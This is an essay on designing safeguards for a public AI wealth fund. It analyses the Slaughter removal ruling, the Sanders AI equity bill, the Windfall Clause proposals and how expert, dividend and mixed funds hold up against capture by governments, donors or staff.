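Chief Justice John Roberts argued that a president who controls officials can be blamed for what they do. He added that an agency insulated from the President often comes to depend more on Congress. That is a reasonable worry about a commission chosen from congressional lists. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of practice and left its limits unclear.

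The Court left some exceptions open. A body that uses no executive power may still have members protected from removal. On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the central bank kept its protections because of its distinct history. Rep. McGarvey's office (2025) described a bill that would house a commission studying a national wealth fund inside the Federal Reserve to keep the commission independent. A body that distributes AI money could not count on the Federal Reserve's exception, which rests on the history of central banking.

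The Sanders bill, introduced 11 days before the ruling, protects its commissioners from dismissal with the same words the Court struck down. A court would probably let the President dismiss them, because the commission would use half the votes in private companies to pursue goals set by Congress and its members would sit within the Treasury. Supporters could argue that the commission would act as a shareholder, since it could not issue regulations or fine anyone. Courts usually strike out an invalid protection and keep the rest of the law. The President could then have great influence over half the votes in every large AI company, which an independent commission is meant to prevent.

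The Congressional Research Service suggests procedural rules that may survive the ruling. Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote. If the commission needed five votes, four members of the President's party could not act alone. A president could still dismiss the other three and leave their seats empty, but then the commission could not act at all. The bill sets no quorum, so the few members left after a purge might claim the right to run the fund, as three did at the Institute of Peace.

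The reach of the Slaughter ruling is still unsettled. In November 2026 a federal appeals court was weighing the dismissal of members of two obscure boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026). The safest course for a founder is to give serving ministers no seats and to keep the government from appointing a majority. Many voters would reasonably dislike this, because it would also keep elected officials at a distance from public money.

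### Writing the mandate

A narrow mandate stops a board from spending the money on something plainly unrelated, but it does much less to stop a board that can reinterpret the mandate's wording. The Sanders commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill does not rank them. So one commission could block a data centre for environmental reasons, and the next could approve it for the sake of jobs. A president who controlled the commission could justify almost any demand on an AI company on public safety grounds.

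The commission would also place representatives on each company's board. They could pursue the five goals even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. *An End to AI Competition*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that companies would compete for the White House's favour instead of for customers. It also points out that representatives on rival boards would share the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

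*Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a libertarian critique in Reason, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calling Sanders's bill "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". The payment would be yearly, not monthly as the headline says. The article adds that companies run against their financial interests would probably not produce much for the public to share. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

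Sanders replies that AI is itself a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, art and research. He adds that a few executives now make these decisions without public input, and that the commission would let Americans refuse developments that harm them. He has a good point about the executives, but it supports public control in general more than this particular arrangement. A fund could share the profits without voting its shares, or vote only on a short list of safety questions.

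Numerical limits leave less room for interpretation than goals do. The expert fund sketched in *The Windfall Clause* would cap the size of each grant and the amount any country could receive. If no recipient could get more than 1% of a year's money, stealing half of it would take at least 50 recipients, which is harder to hide than one fraudulent deal like those at 1MDB. A thief could still set up 50 front organisations. Caps can also be unfair. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so a 10% limit per country would leave Indians with much less than an equal share.

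### Overrides and published reasons

A board that can reject its panel's advice for any reason can undo every protection that applies to the panel. The founder could allow overrides only on listed grounds, such as fraud or a conflict of interest, and require a written explanation. Australia's 2024 law limits its minister in roughly this way, but its security exception has shown how much a broad ground can cover.

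The Windfall Clause report suggests written reasons for important decisions, rewards for whistleblowers, and a rule that at least two people approve every transaction. Requiring two approvals stops a lone official from diverting money, but not two officials working together. Published reasons prevent silent vetoes, though people can write false ones, as DOGE did with ChatGPT's help.

The report's sketch also includes anonymous votes. A donor who bribes or threatens a member cannot check whether that person obeyed, so bribes and threats are less effective. A unanimous vote still reveals how each member voted, and anonymity also protects a member who favours friends. A fund could publish its collective reasons, the vote count and any declared conflicts while keeping individual votes secret. Members with a conflict would have to leave the room.

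The Sanders bill relies on disclosure instead. At least every quarter, the commission would publish how it had voted its shares, which would make steady favouritism towards one company visible. The bill also requires yearly reports on what commissioners do as members of company boards. But it bars commissioners from those boards and sends other representatives, so, read literally, the reporting rule would cover nobody.

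### The right to sue

A right to sue lets someone outside the fund enforce its rules. The bill gives citizens no special right to sue the commission, but the expert fund sketched in *The Windfall Clause* lets outsiders sue under the contract.

American courts use much the same test that the appeals court applied to the Institute of Peace to decide whether the First Amendment binds a corporation. So if a fund stays outside the government, the President cannot dismiss its board, but a rejected applicant also cannot claim that the fund violated the First Amendment. A founder could replace that protection by writing a ban on viewpoint screening into the contract and letting applicants enforce it.

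The right would need limits. If every rejected applicant could ask a judge to reconsider the quality of a proposal, legal fees would use up much of the money and judges would end up choosing the grants. A claim that the fund broke its own rules is narrower and easier to prove. Even a good claim may succeed too late. The Institute of Peace's staff lost control of its building before they won in court. A contract could therefore require the fund to hold disputed money in a separate account until a judge decides.

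### Leaving a captured fund

The Windfall Clause report sketches a design that would divide the money among several trusts in different countries. A government that seized one would not get the others, and donors could send future payments elsewhere.

Splitting a fund among trusts in several countries protects against losing everything, but it doesn't reduce the average loss unless some of the countries are safer. If each trust has a 10% chance of being seized over 20 years, a fund held in one trust has a 10% chance of losing everything. With five equal trusts whose risks are independent, that chance falls to 0.001%, but the chance of losing at least one trust rises to 41%. The average loss is 10% of the money in both cases.

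The risks are also unlikely to be independent. If all five trusts held shares in American AI companies, the US government could reach every one through company law or sanctions, wherever the trustees lived.

Someone must also decide when a trust is captured. A donor with that power could punish a trust for funding a critic. The decision would be safer with judges from another country or a randomly chosen group of beneficiaries. A captured trust's money should go to the remaining trusts or to equal payments, never back to the donor.

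### Three designs under attack

Suppose a country of 50 million people sets up a fund that can spend $10 billion a year. It could let experts choose every recipient, pay each resident $200, or pay each resident $140 and let experts allocate the remaining $3 billion.

| Attacker | Expert fund | Equal dividend | Mixed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile government | Could steer up to $10 billion to friends | Could cut payments or strike groups off the list | Could steer up to $3 billion, and tamper with the list |
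| Controlling donor | Could make panels afraid to fund critics | Could win the public's loyalty | Could do both on a smaller scale |
| Like-minded staff | Could screen out opponents for years | Would have almost nothing to screen | Could screen only the $3 billion |

The expert fund is the most exposed to all three attackers, but it is the only one that could spend the whole $10 billion on research and other public goods. Rules against dismissal would make it safer from the government but would not help against capture by like-minded staff, because the rules would protect them too. Several panels with different appointers and paired tests of reviewers would be more useful against that kind of capture.

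The equal dividend protects very well against capture by staff and fairly well against capture by a government, because any cut affects everyone at once. It protects less well against the donor. If payments rise and fall with AI share prices, 50 million recipients have a financial reason to oppose strict AI laws, so the donor company would have their support without needing to influence the fund.

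The mixed fund limits how much an attacker can steer, but politicians can still try to change how it splits money between payments and grants. A candidate could promise to end the grants, which would raise each person's payment by $60 a year. Most voters would notice the $60 long before they noticed the loss of a laboratory. The mixed design therefore depends on a fixed split that a government cannot change just before an election.

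### A fund that nobody can correct

Rules that keep attackers out can also keep out people with good reasons to change the fund. Voting thresholds are the clearest example. On a seven-member board, raising the threshold for changing a rule means an attacker must win over more members, but it also means a smaller minority can block a sensible reform.

| Votes needed to change a rule | Members an attacker must win over | Members who can block a correction |
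|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Rules that are hard to change can lock in a founder's innocent mistake. A founder in 2026 might require the fund to spend half its money on retraining office workers, and by 2040 there might be no office jobs to train them for. Such rules can also protect capture that happened before they took effect. If a founder fills the first board with allies, gives them ten-year terms and requires six votes for any change, the rules protect those allies.

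Delaying rule changes is often better than setting a very high voting threshold for them. Norway's constitution can change only if an election takes place between the proposal and the vote, but the ethical rules of its fund had no such protection. An AI fund could require the same for changes to its mandate or to the split between grants and dividends. Voters would then have a chance to reject an attempted takeover, but the delay could also keep a harmful rule in force for several years.

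Emergency powers could shorten the wait, if they only allowed members to stop payments. Suppose any three of seven members could suspend a grant for 90 days, but five had to agree before the money went anywhere else. Three members could then interrupt a theft without gaining control of the money. They could also abuse the power to block good grants, so the same grant should not be suspended repeatedly.

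If the whole board stopped working, the fund could pay out its income equally until a new board took office. This would remove most of the reward for paralysing the board, except for people who already wanted equal payments.
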